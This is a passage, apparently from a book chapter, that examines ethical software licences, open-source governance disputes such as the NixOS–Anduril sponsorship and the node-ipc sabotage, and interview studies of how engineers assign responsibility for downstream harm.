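Stallman argues more broadly that a typical system combines hundreds of components, so if each author could ban something, users would have to read all the licences before starting any task. The bans he imagines in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* range from processing pork to processing spinach. Licences can also be legally incompatible. Version 3 of the GPL, a widely used free-software licence, requires anyone who distributes modified code to pass on the same freedoms, so nobody can add a ban on surveillance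 to a program that contains GPL code.

People also disagree about what is harmful. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spine, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. Perens wrote in 1999 that a program must be equally usable by an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organization, and that such arguments belong in Congress.

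Stallman's third objection is that licences depend on courts for enforcement, and a government that tortures people can have a case against it dismissed on grounds of national security. Finally, he thinks developers should not have this kind of power over users at all, just as a company that sells pens should not control what its customers write. He accepts that developers can influence how people use a program by choosing its features. In his view, the developer of a face-matching library may therefore leave out a tool for searching crowds but may not forbid somebody else to add one.

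The last two objections seem to conflict, since a ban nobody can enforce gives the developer no power. Stallman's position makes more sense if such bans mainly restrain people who take licences seriously, as the first well-known dispute suggests they do.

### "Good, not Evil"

In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford took the MIT licence and added one line: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The result is known as the JSON licence, after the data-exchange format that Crockford popularized. In *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, Fontana (2017) could not tell whether Crockford meant the line as a joke, a political statement or both.

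Lawyers had to take Crockford's "Good, not Evil" line seriously because his tools became popular and the licence defined neither term. Some argued that no court would enforce the line. The Free Software Foundation replied that users could not count on that, and classed the licence as non-free. IBM's lawyers asked Crockford for an exception, and he gave the company and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use one of the tools for evil.

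The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects, accepted the licence for years. In October 2016 a member complained that the licence was "substantially hindering downstream adoption", and Apache soon banned new uses of it. The maintainer of the main Java library under the licence later dropped those terms too.

There is no sign that Crockford's clause prevented any harmful use. It did cause trouble for companies and foundations that read licences carefully, which is roughly what one would expect from Stallman's argument. But the wording was unusually vague, so its failure is weaker evidence against clauses that name a particular use.

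### Lerna bans 16 organizations

A later attempt excluded organizations by name. In August 2018 Jamie Kyle, a lead programmer of Lerna, a tool for managing large JavaScript projects, changed its MIT licence to exclude organizations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had been separating migrant children from their parents. Kyle told Vice (*Major Open Source Project Revokes Access to Companies That Work with ICE*, 2018) that he acted after seeing a video of a toddler who, reunited with his family after months in detention, could not look his mother in the face.

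The new text excluded 16 organizations, including Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and two universities. The developers could confirm that only Microsoft and Palantir used Lerna. Palantir replied that its contracts were with the part of ICE that investigates human trafficking and child exploitation. Whether or not that was a full account of Palantir's work, a ban on a whole organization covers everything it does, including work the author might support.

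Other lead developers had agreed to the change, but one of them, Daniel Stockman, had reversed it by August 30. In an apology quoted in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*, Stockman called the clause "unenforceable" and its impact "almost 100% negative". Stockman still thought ICE should be abolished but did not believe a licence would help. Stockman also removed Kyle from the project, citing earlier breaches of its code of conduct.

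Eric Raymond, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, objected that the ban violated clause 5. Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software* reports that he feared that if such exclusions became common, nobody could be sure when it was legal to use a piece of code. Kyle had said he was excited about the idea of suing the companies, but the ban did not last long enough for anyone to test it in court. Even under the ban, the companies could have kept using the versions they had received under the ordinary MIT licence.

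### Chef loses some code and drops a contract

A year later, a developer protested by withdrawing his code instead of changing a licence. Chef sold software for configuring servers, and in September 2019 people learned that ICE was a customer. Seth Vargo, a former employee, had written several add-on packages that Chef's customers relied on. He deleted them from RubyGems, the site that distributed them. On the page for one of the packages, *Chef Sugar*, he wrote that he had "a moral and ethical obligation" to keep his code from being used for evil.

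Some customers' systems stopped working. Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, told employees that day that he found family separation wrong but that it was not the company's job to choose among government agencies. By September 20, the company had put Vargo's packages back online, which their open-source licence allowed. In the rush, it also replaced his name as author of one package, a mistake it later corrected.

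On September 23 Crist reversed his position. He said Chef would let its contracts with ICE and the border agency expire over the following year, and would donate an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from those contracts to charities helping affected families.

The licence had therefore made Vargo's deletion ineffective within days, but the company still did what he wanted. It is hard to say how much the deletion contributed. Crist credited employees who had argued for a change over the previous year, but they had not persuaded him before the outage. The protest could not take the code away from ICE, which remained as free as anyone else to use it.

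### The Hippocratic License and its critics

Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, released the Hippocratic License that same month. The first version was essentially the MIT licence with a ban on uses that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people. When the Open Source Initiative pointed out that the licence did not meet its definition of open source, Ehmke replied that the current structure of open source kept developers from protecting their labour from organizations like ICE. She called this "an Open Source™ problem" rather than a licence problem, in a post quoted by It's FOSS.

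Perens sympathized with her aims but thought the licence could not work. Copyright covers copying, changing and performing a work, so he doubted that a judge would use it to punish harm to a third party. Many of the worst offenders are governments, which can often escape such suits. He also found the terms self-contradictory. For example, a successful open-source program can ruin a company that sells a competing product, and the company's owners might then count as underprivileged people harmed by the software. Perens argued that the licence would forbid even a just war, such as the one his father fought against the Nazis, because the losing side would become underprivileged.

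The objections about courts and governments are strong. The others depend on a very loose reading of "underprivileged", although a defendant's lawyer would probably argue for that reading.

Ehmke soon replaced the vague wording. Boing Boing (2019) reported that by October 2019 the licence referred to harm that violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In March 2020 she argued on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list that the licence did not discriminate against any group or field of endeavor, since it only forbade human-rights violations. She also argued that it relied on standards the world's nations had agreed on rather than on personal belief.

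Basing a licence's restrictions on human rights largely answers the complaint that each author would impose a private morality. But Weimer (2020) argues in *Ethical open source licensing* that people still disagree about who can violate human rights, whether anyone can waive them and how to balance one against another. Weimer also thought it extremely unlikely that a court would enforce a copyright claim that depended on proving a human-rights violation when nobody had prosecuted the violation itself. Even if the software's author won, the violator could switch to other software.

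Perens made a more basic objection in October 2019, during a discussion of another ethical licence. He wrote in *The Vaccine License* (Perens, 2019) that good societies impose ethics collectively, through courts and governments, and do not let individuals impose theirs on others. But private owners routinely refuse customers and set conditions, and contract law generally allows this. His objection works better as a reason for a community to prefer neutral licences than as a reason to deny individual authors the choice.

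Supporters reply that free-software licences have always set conditions. In Third Bit's *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022), a programmer who uses that licence for personal projects argues that the GPL's conditions are just ones that hackers of the 1980s and early 1990s were comfortable arguing about. That is fair, but the GPL's conditions apply when somebody distributes the code, and people are free to run it as they like.

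### How version 3 works

The Organization for Ethical Source, which promotes licences of this kind, produced version 3 with the Corporate Accountability Lab, a legal non-profit. The licence's standards come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two international human-rights covenants and the International Labour Organization. The drafters kept the principles that can apply to private companies as well as states. Developers can add modules on subjects such as labour rights, supply chains and environmental destruction.

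If a user breaks the terms and ignores a request to stop, the author can sue. The main remedy is an injunction, a court order forbidding the violator to use the software. The licence also tries to give victims of an abuse their own right to sue. According to the Organization for Ethical Source, no other ethical open-source licence does this. If a judge strikes out one of the more experimental clauses, the rest should remain in force.

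This would make the licence much stronger than Crockford's line, but the organization acknowledges that no court has tested it. Developers can get free legal advice from the Corporate Accountability Lab but not representation in court. The organization no longer argues that the licence meets the Open Source Definition. It writes that the licence fails to conform "by design", because it rejects the idea that technology is neutral.

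It is unclear how many projects use the licence. The organization lists featured adopters but gives no total in its FAQ. It had registered version 2.1 with SPDX, a standard catalogue of licences, but not yet version 3.

### Use restrictions on AI models

Developers of AI models have accepted use restrictions much more readily. In 2018 a group of researchers and lawyers proposed Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), behavioral-use licences for models, code and applications. Contractor and colleagues set out the case for them. The team included Brent Hecht, who had also led the proposal that conferences ask authors about harm.

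They argued that without such a licence, a developer worried about misuse has to choose between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Legislation is slow, and a developer knows things about a particular model that no general law could cover. For example, a program that recognizes objects in pictures might do badly in poor light. Security footage is often dark, so the developer could forbid using the program for "law enforcement, security, or surveillance". The developer of a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States could likewise forbid its use elsewhere.

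Such clauses turn a warning in a paper into a condition that the author can enforce. Contractor and colleagues also expected companies to comply without a lawsuit, since companies already have lawyers check the licences of the software they use. The IBM episode supports this, but it also shows that lawyers may object to a vague clause even when the company intends no harm.

A variant called OpenRAIL lets people use, change and share a model freely as long as they obey the listed restrictions and pass them on. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both used licences of this type. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and some of the same researchers repeated the count in a 2025 follow-up.

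| Date | Models with a licence | Models under RAIL licences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | – | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | – | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 174,163 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | almost 650,000 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The last number of models is calculated from the published share. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) describe this as continued growth in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. The number of models nearly doubled, but the share fell by half, while ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5 percent of licensed models. Some licences may have been classified differently in the two counts, since the earlier one listed Meta's Llama 2 licence separately.

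The totals also overstate how many people made a moral choice. McDuff and colleagues attribute much of the early growth to a few popular models and the projects derived from them. Anyone who adapts such a model has to keep its restrictions, and so adds to the count even if they never thought about them.

Some developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The makers of Stable Diffusion switched to an open-source licence and then back. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers care about misuse but are unsure about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

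In 2025 they also found that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking". Scanning code can show whether a company uses a model, but it cannot easily show what the company uses it for. Academics who release a small model have little chance of discovering that somebody is breaking its terms.

Partly in response to these licences, the Open Source Initiative wrote a separate definition for AI, the Open Source AI Definition, which it announced on October 28, 2024 (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). The definition keeps the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses does not qualify. Developers must also release the trained model, the code used to train it and, where possible, the training data.

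PEReN, a French government office that advises on digital regulation, takes a different view of openness and prefers highly open models whose licences forbid unethical use.

### An image library and an unlawful search

Suppose a programmer publishes a library that finds the same person in different photographs. A security firm runs it on pictures of demonstrators and sells their names, in a country where the law forbids this without a court order. The table shows how much the choice of licence matters in this case.

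| | MIT licence | Hippocratic License 3 | Behavioral-use licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid the search? | No | Probably, as a violation of privacy | Yes, if it has a clause on unlawful use or surveillance |
| What could the author seek in court? | Nothing over the surveillance | An order to stop using the library | Usually the same |
| Who else could sue under the licence? | Nobody | The demonstrators, if a court accepts the clause | Normally nobody |
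| Is the library open source? | Yes | No | No |

Under the MIT licence, the programmer can still report the firm to the authorities, publicize what it did and refuse to give it technical support. A stricter licence for the next version would not affect the copy the firm already has. Deleting the library from a distribution site might cause a brief outage, as it did at Chef, but anybody with a copy could put it back. If the firm sold a product containing the library without the copyright notice, the programmer could sue, but the firm could comply by restoring the notice.

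Under the Hippocratic License, the programmer would first ask the firm to stop and then have to pay for a lawsuit. The court would need to decide whether the licence was valid and whether the search violated human rights. If the programmer won, the firm would lose one library, which it could replace with a similar one under the MIT licence.

The outcome under a behavioral-use licence depends on its wording. McDuff and colleagues compared seven such licences in 2024 and found that almost all forbade illegal uses, but only two specifically banned the police from using live biometric identification in public places. A general clause on illegal use would cover this case, and it would be easy to apply if a regulator had already ruled against the firm, but then the law would have dealt with the firm anyway. If the country later legalized the search, only a clause that named surveillance would still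 forbid it.

If the library ran as an online service, the programmer could cut off the firm's account without going to court, and could see some of what customers were doing. With a downloaded library, neither the programmer nor the demonstrators would know about the search unless somebody at the firm talked or a reporter found out. But an online service would give up one of the main attractions of open source, which is that people can run the code on their own computers.

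## What else can an open-source project refuse?

An open-source licence determines who may use the code. The people who run a project still choose whose money to take, which contributors to trust, which features to build, whom to help in their chat rooms and what to put in the next release. Developers who worry about societal impact have therefore moved their disputes from the licence to these decisions.

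### Who decides, and how to object

A small library often has one maintainer, who can publish anything. Linux is still led by its founder, Linus Torvalds. Other projects have an elected council, or a foundation whose board holds the money and signs contracts. Contributors seldom have equal votes. In LWN's *Comments on "A leadership crisis in the Nix community"* (2024), a reader called skissane describes projects where the founder has a veto or the leaders pick their own successors. Decisions about money may have separate rules. For example, OpenSSL's *Sponsorship Policy* allows only the encryption project's management committee, or somebody it authorizes, to accept a sponsor.

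People who dislike a decision can argue, stop working or, where there are elections, vote. They can also *fork* the project, which means copying the code and developing it separately under their own rules. Copying the code takes minutes, but a fork soon needs volunteers, servers and users who trust it. Even so, being able to fork gives contributors some power over leaders they didn't elect.

### A deepfake tool with house rules

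Some projects discourage uses that their licence allows. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 11 people from a project that makes software for *deepfakes*, videos that put one person's face on another's body. Earlier research had found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent.

The project's leaders published a statement that the software was for ethical uses and that they would not support other uses. They banned people who asked for help with pornography. The ban covered consensual pornography too, because one leader did not want to investigate who had agreed to what. The program takes some effort to set up, so refusing help probably stops some beginners, but it does not stop people who need no help or who lie about their plans.

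The leaders also considered building restrictions into the software, such as a filter to refuse pornographic images or a watermark to identify every video as fake. They decided against such restrictions, mainly because anyone can delete a filter from open code. One leader feared that users would then move to a fork with neither the filter nor the project's rules. Some members also felt that forced restrictions would invade users' computers.

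Another member thought technical restrictions would stop a lot of people, since most who want such videos only want the end result and are not good programmers. That is a fair point about beginners, but it holds only until one good programmer publishes a copy without the filter. A service that processes videos on its own servers avoids this problem because users never get the code.

Many members doubted that their choices mattered much. The original face-swapping program was already circulating, and they expected others to develop it if they stopped. Some compared their tool to paint or Photoshop and left the ethics to the user. Yet the same people wrote and enforced rules, so they evidently accepted some responsibility for the help they gave, if not for the code.

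The project's reputation mattered as well as conscience. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosts the code, had put the project's page behind a login. One leader told Widder and colleagues that the public statements were a response to these restrictions. GitHub also required the project to have a code of conduct before it would remove the login. A rival project had apparently faced no such restrictions, though its page linked to a pornographic site for technical support.

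The project also set its rules aside when they conflicted with improving the software. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography, but ignored this because the reports helped him fix bugs. Widder and colleagues did not measure misuse, so it is unclear how much the rules prevented.

### A weapons company sponsors a conference

NixOS is an operating system based on Linux. Volunteers maintain Nixpkgs, its large collection of software packages. In August 2023, after discussing the issue, the organizers of its conference, NixCon, accepted sponsorship from Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons. They also accepted a talk by an Anduril employee. The volunteers who streamed the conference decided not to distribute Anduril's talks.

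Three days before the event, the project's marketing team promoted the sponsor, Anduril, on social media, and some members objected strongly. The venue, the Technical University of Darmstadt, then asked whether the sponsorship complied with its policies and gave the organizers four hours to complete the paperwork. The organizers learned from this about civil clauses, in which German universities commit themselves to peaceful research. They dropped Anduril 48 hours before the event, though they had not changed their minds about weapons. The NixOS Foundation, which handles the project's money and legal affairs, attributed the decision to uncertainty about the university's policy and the risk to the event.

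The following year, the organizers of a North American conference accepted Anduril as a sponsor again. According to minutes quoted in the project's forum thread *NixCon NA 2024 is getting sponsored by Anduril*, the foundation "doesn't discriminate" and would go along with the local organizers. In response, 232 people signed *An Open Letter* by NixOS Users Against MIC Sponsorship ("MIC" stands for military-industrial complex). They asked the foundation to declare that it did not want the community used to advertise that industry. They took no position on donations or code from such companies and wanted the companies' employees to remain welcome at conferences.

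In the forum thread *Should organizations relating to the defense sector being able to sponsor NixOS?*, one opponent of Anduril's sponsorship argued that if one country built autonomous weapons, others would build their own. The same person thought people felt strongly because Anduril was probably using their work to build its systems. Defenders replied that democracies need weapons, and that open source had always accepted good code from anyone, including the US National Security Agency. LWN readers added that people disagree about which legal businesses are immoral, and that Anduril had recently shared a crash fix that might have taken someone else months to find.

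The signatories had a good answer to the point about code. They objected only to advertising, and a project can merge a fix from Anduril without putting the company's logo on a banner. Their answer to the point about disagreement was weaker, because declining a lawful sponsor on moral grounds requires a moral judgment, and the foundation had no agreed way of making one.

The sponsorship was worth about $5,000. One forum user counted that the signatories had submitted 29 percent of the proposed changes to Nixpkgs, excluding those from an automated account. The count does not show how many of them would have left, but losing even a few regular contributors would deprive the project of work worth far more than $5,000. The organizers made a small concession by cancelling sponsors' promotional videos and the logos on screens during breaks.

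After the conference, the NixOS Foundation published its *Event Sponsorship Policy*, under which a committee of five considers each sponsor. Two members represent the organizers, and the others come from the foundation's board, the moderators and the marketing team. An objector must explain why the sponsor would impede the project's mission. If the committee cannot agree, the sponsor needs four votes, so any two members can block it. Critics in *NixOS Foundation Event Sponsorship Policy* complained that only the moderator was likely to speak for ordinary contributors and that the other four could outvote that person, and one of these critics stopped donating.

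Contributors had few formal means of objecting. As another reader pointed out on LWN, a Dutch foundation has no members or shareholders, so the board answered mostly to itself. The project's founder, Eelco Dolstra, left the board in May 2024, according to the NixOS Foundation. Commenters on LWN's *Eelco Dolstra steps down from NixOS Foundation board* (2024) disagreed about why he left. One thought the main grievance was interference with moderators and with decisions the community had already reached. Another thought his critics saw the interference as a way of helping Anduril. By then former contributors had announced two forks, Aux and Lix, though davidgerard (2024) noted in *Eelco Dolstra steps down from NixOS Foundation board* that Aux had no code yet.

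### The elected committee inherits the dispute

NixOS then adopted a constitution and elected a steering committee. By April 2025 the committee had banned Anduril from advertising jobs on the forum. It explained only that the controversy had grown beyond what moderators could resolve, and did not mention weapons. It promised a general policy that would not single out one company.

A committee member who opposed the restrictions wrote in *Leaving the Nix/NixOS community* that the committee was split four to two over Anduril's sponsorships and job advertisements. The member argued that excluding Anduril harmed NixOS much more than it harmed the company. The ban stopped Anduril from using the project's good name, which was what the open letter's signatories wanted. They had not set out to weaken the company, which can certainly manage without a forum for advertising jobs.

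In August 2025 another committee member took a job at Anduril. Most contributors found out only when a user called nyan posted about it on the forum the next month. Replying to nyan in *SC member @tomberek works for Anduril*, colleagues explained that he had told them almost immediately and that members do not vote on matters involving their employers. One thought the job weakened Anduril's position, because tomberek could no longer vote on anything that concerned it. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest before the election, so voters had reasonably expected to hear about new ones.

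That September, most of the moderators resigned and accused the committee of interfering in their work. *Stepping Back from the NixOS Moderation Bootstrap Process* (Sørensen, 2026) reports that voters in the November election gave a seat to one of those moderators and re-elected the committee member who worked for Anduril. Sørensen, a critic of the committee's approach to moderation, also won a seat, but the results are not in dispute. An election is a fair way for a divided community to choose its leaders, but they may be just as divided as the community.

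Later troubles had less to do with weapons. The Nixpkgs core team, which led work on the package collection, disbanded in 2026. It blamed the committee for micromanagement and poor communication, and did not mention Anduril.

Some members wanted to go further and change the licence. In *Anduril's threat is existential*, one suggested adding a little code under a restrictive licence to every file, so that companies like Anduril would have to work from an old copy. Another thought this would be technically easy, but that the people who needed to agree never would, because a preference for free software was one of the few values nobody disputed.

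### Linux removes Russian maintainers

On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, removed close to a dozen people with links to Russia from the kernel's list of maintainers, each responsible for part of the code. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, confirmed the removals five days later.

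Geert Uytterhoeven, another kernel developer, called the explanation vague and feared that it would allow further abuse, according to Hackread. The maintainer James Bottomley then published the lawyers' advice, which It's FOSS quotes. According to the advice, nobody could be on the list if their employer was under US sanctions or belonged to a company that was. Working with such people in other ways would also be "subject to restrictions".

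Some maintainers fitted that description better than others. The Insider found that one had used an email address at a subsidiary of Sberbank, Russia's state-owned bank. Another had an address at mail.ru, a public email service, which alone is weak evidence of who employed them. The project's leaders may have known more, but outsiders could not check, because the first announcement gave neither the rule nor the evidence. Publishing the lawyers' advice at the start would have answered much of Uytterhoeven's complaint.

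The removals did not affect anybody's right to use Linux. A Russian company can still copy and change the kernel, as the licence allows, but its employees may lose their say over the official version.

Torvalds made his view of the war clear in a remark that The Insider used as its headline, but the stated reason for the removals was sanctions law. That law mattered because of where the project's leaders live. A commenter on LWN (2024) pointed out that many kernel maintainers are in the United States and do not want to go to jail for breaching its sanctions, and argued that leaders living in Russia would have worried about Russian law instead. Legal compulsion therefore shows which government can punish a project's leaders, but it does not show that the community has considered a harm.

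### A maintainer attacks his own users

Brandon Nozaki Miller maintained node-ipc, a JavaScript library that lets programs exchange messages. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, he released versions that looked up the location of the user's internet address. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-23812 Detail*, the code overwrote the user's files with a heart emoji if the address was in Russia or Belarus.

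Computing's *Open source dev sabotages own library to target Russian and Belarusian users* reports that Miller described a related module, peacenotwar, as "a non-violent protest". He removed the destructive code within hours, but nobody knows how many users lost files. Later versions only left a message about the war on the user's computer. By then the library had also reached people who had never chosen it, because the command-line tool for Vue.js, a popular kit for building web pages, depended on it. PortSwigger's *GUI-rilla warfare* reports that Vue's developers released clean versions.

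Showing users a message they can delete is a protest, but destroying their files is an attack. An internet address is also a very poor way to choose whose files to destroy, because it doesn't show whether the user is a government office or a Belarusian who opposes the war. An open-source licence may not discriminate against any group of people, but Miller's code did something harsher than a discriminatory licence would have done.

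Miller could publish the node-ipc release without anyone else's approval, whereas *Hypocrite Commits* had to get its flawed code past Linux's reviewers. Users defended themselves mainly by avoiding his versions, and some also began to question his other libraries, which had about four million downloads. CNCF's *npm Library ‘node-ipc’ Sabotaged with npm Library ‘peacenotwar’ in Protest* classifies the incident as a case of a malicious maintainer.

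### Judgment of harm, law or fear of losing people

The table compares the grounds for each decision. The entries for motive are partly inference, since people rarely explained all their reasons.

| Decision | Who made it | Own judgment of harm? | Legal compulsion? | Threat of losing contributors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake project refuses help with pornography | Informal leaders | Yes, with concern for reputation | No | No |
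| NixCon drops Anduril, 2023 | Conference organizers | No, they had accepted the sponsor | No, but the venue's policy was a concern | Possibly, after the protests |
| NixOS bars Anduril's job advertisements | Elected committee | Not in its stated reasons | No | Probably |
| Linux removes maintainers | Project leaders, with legal advice | Not in their stated reasons | Yes | No |
| node-ipc overwrites files | One maintainer | Yes | No | No |

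Only the two smallest groups of decision-makers acted openly on their own judgment of harm. One person can quickly decide that a war justifies sabotage, and a few friends can agree not to help with pornography. The larger NixOS community never agreed about weapons, so its leaders acted when a venue or a quarrel among contributors forced them to. Five decisions are too few to establish that a group's size matters, but it is plausible, because a large project attracts people who agree on little besides software.

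The freedom to fork had opposite effects in two of these projects. The deepfake project's leaders added no restrictions because they feared that users would leave. At NixOS, contributors who wanted a sponsor excluded threatened to leave, and a project cannot easily replace the people who maintain its packages.

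## Whom do engineers hold responsible for downstream harm?

Codes, checklists and licences come from outside, but in their daily work engineers mostly decide for themselves whether a possible harm is their responsibility. Since 2020, researchers have interviewed several groups of engineers about this. The engineers seldom denied that their work could hurt people, but usually thought someone else should prevent the harm.

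Engineers who disclaimed responsibility for downstream harm gave roughly five reasons: they were too far from the eventual use, they could not know about it, it was someone else's job, they had no power to change anything, or the harm would happen anyway. Each can be a good or bad excuse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that regulators divide responsibility for AI systems according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These four criteria also help in judging individuals.

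### Too far from the harm

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Software engineers work with *modules*, self-contained pieces of code that other people can use without knowing how they work. The interviewees saw modules as links in a supply chain that runs from general research to finished products. They believed that people near the end of the chain, who build for a particular use, have the most control over harm.

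One academic near the beginning of the chain had helped develop a procedure for optimizing almost any machine-learning model. When asked about worrying uses, he could think only of "general ways in which you can abuse machine learning". Another interviewee compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses for gun barrels.

One engineer had built a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software because he had not written it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client who deployed the system had final responsibility.

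Engineers near the end of the chain often passed responsibility on too, so distance is not the whole explanation. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that program managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

The academic can fairly cite his distance from downstream harm, because his procedure helps everyone who trains models and he can't limit it to harmless ones. Distance is a poor excuse when a particular misuse is obvious and a small change would make it harder. Another team in the study distributed tools for face detection, which finds the faces in a picture, but removed parts that would have made it easy to build face recognition, which identifies the people. Skilled programmers could still train such a system themselves, with more work. Widder and Nafus suggest that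 engineers stop asking whether they have full control and ask what their work makes easier or harder. Engineers can often answer that question without knowing who the users will be.

### Not knowing what will happen

In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists, from ten North American universities, whose research had led or could lead to systems for the general public. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had experienced some. Yet none looked for them unless a grant application, ethics board or conference required it. Ten said they spent too little time considering them, and four spent none.

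They described real obstacles, including pressure to publish, a lack of established methods and too few colleagues from other backgrounds. A new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Several others argued, less convincingly, that research meant to do good needed less scrutiny. The tomato harvester caused harm even though its developers had not intended any.

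Do and colleagues distinguish unintended consequences, which nobody aimed for, from unanticipated ones, which nobody foresaw. People often confuse the two, but many harms are unintended and still easy to foresee. One interviewee had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had not anticipated this but accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us", which suggests the outcome was foreseeable.

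Ignorance excuses people who made a reasonable effort to find out about possible harms, and that effort may be small. One researcher changed topics after strangers on Reddit pointed out a problem with a project. A doctoral student dropped an idea because an adviser saw harmful uses for it. In both cases other people noticed the danger without any formal method, so asking a few people at the start is not much to expect of researchers.

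Ignorance is a better excuse for harms that come from combining several parts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that some risks appear only when different suppliers' technologies interact, and that suppliers often keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Employers can keep their own engineers ignorant too. One person interviewed by Widder and Nafus did not know whether the US Army used the software the team was building, and wanted to be told where it went and for what purpose. An engineer who asks and gets no answer has a much better excuse than one who prefers not to know.

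### Somebody else's job

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. The practitioners assigned much of the responsibility to the lawmakers, employers and clients who acted before them. One said an organization's main question about data was "is this legal?", and that ethics was "nice to think about". Another trusted the company's motto but could not remember what its letters stood for. The practitioners also assigned responsibility to the users who came after them, and some even to the machines, which can learn to behave in ways nobody planned.

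They also kept some responsibility for themselves, because their clients did not understand the technology. As one put it, there is always somebody "telling you what to do, not how to do it". This undermines the claim that ethical decisions belong to the client. If only the engineer knows that a system could err in two different ways, the client cannot choose between them until the engineer explains them.

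Researchers made a similar mistake by leaving downstream harm to institutional review boards, which US rules do not allow to consider the wider effects of research on society. One researcher told Do and colleagues that the boards' "whole point" was to make sure research was ethical.

A division of labour is still reasonable. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that engineers should concentrate on ethical questions within their own domain, where they can influence the result. It would make little sense for every programmer to form a separate opinion on export law. Engineers can leave such questions to someone else if that person exists, knows the job is theirs, and has the information and authority to do it.

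Widder and Nafus found that some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors, who had little authority over the product. A user-experience researcher left an ethics assessment to the engineers, saying it "was not my role", although he was the one who talked to customers. An engineer at another company said nobody had given him any time to think about responsible AI.

### What engineering students learn to leave out

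Engineers may acquire some of these habits at university. In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) surveyed 245 students each year for four years. The students began engineering degrees in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. The table shows how they rated the importance of three things to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5.

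| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

By their fourth year, the students also cared somewhat less about improving society, helping people in need, promoting racial understanding and being active in their communities. Their average score for these goals fell from 2.90 to 2.72 on a four-point scale. The students still cared about these goals, but on average they had moved away from the priorities in their profession's codes.

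Students thought their programs emphasized science and innovation more than ethics, policy and the humanities. Those who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year tended to lose less of their concern. Cech concludes that the programs caused the decline, but the data can't prove this. Students who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to notice it in their courses. The statistical models explained only about 5 percent of the differences in how much students changed, even after including gender and college. The study also had no comparison group from other subjects, so some of the decline may be ordinary disillusionment among people in their early twenties.

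Cech later published a larger version of the study, which covered 326 students and followed some of them into work, according to Glessmer (2025). UNC Charlotte's summary, *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, reports that interest in public welfare did not return among those who took engineering jobs. Cech told NSPE that one cause was "depoliticization", the belief that engineers can and should keep culture and politics out of technical work. A student who learns this belief will probably find it natural to treat social effects as someone else's responsibility.

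### No power to change it

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system and what they had done. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The respondents volunteered for a survey about ethics, so these numbers don't show how common such concerns are among engineers in general, but their accounts are more useful as evidence of what happens after somebody objects.

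The outcome depended heavily on how much of the business the objection threatened. When one engineer reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. In another case, he worried that rounding house coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance, and suggested that the program flag borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An employee of a payday lender objected to the whole business model but saw no point in saying so, because the founders were very unlikely to close the company.

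Some engineers got their way by offering a business reason. One who was worried about surveillance persuaded managers to stop developing software that identified faces and to work instead on checking whether two photographs showed the same person. He argued that the team had too few people for the harder task of identifying faces.

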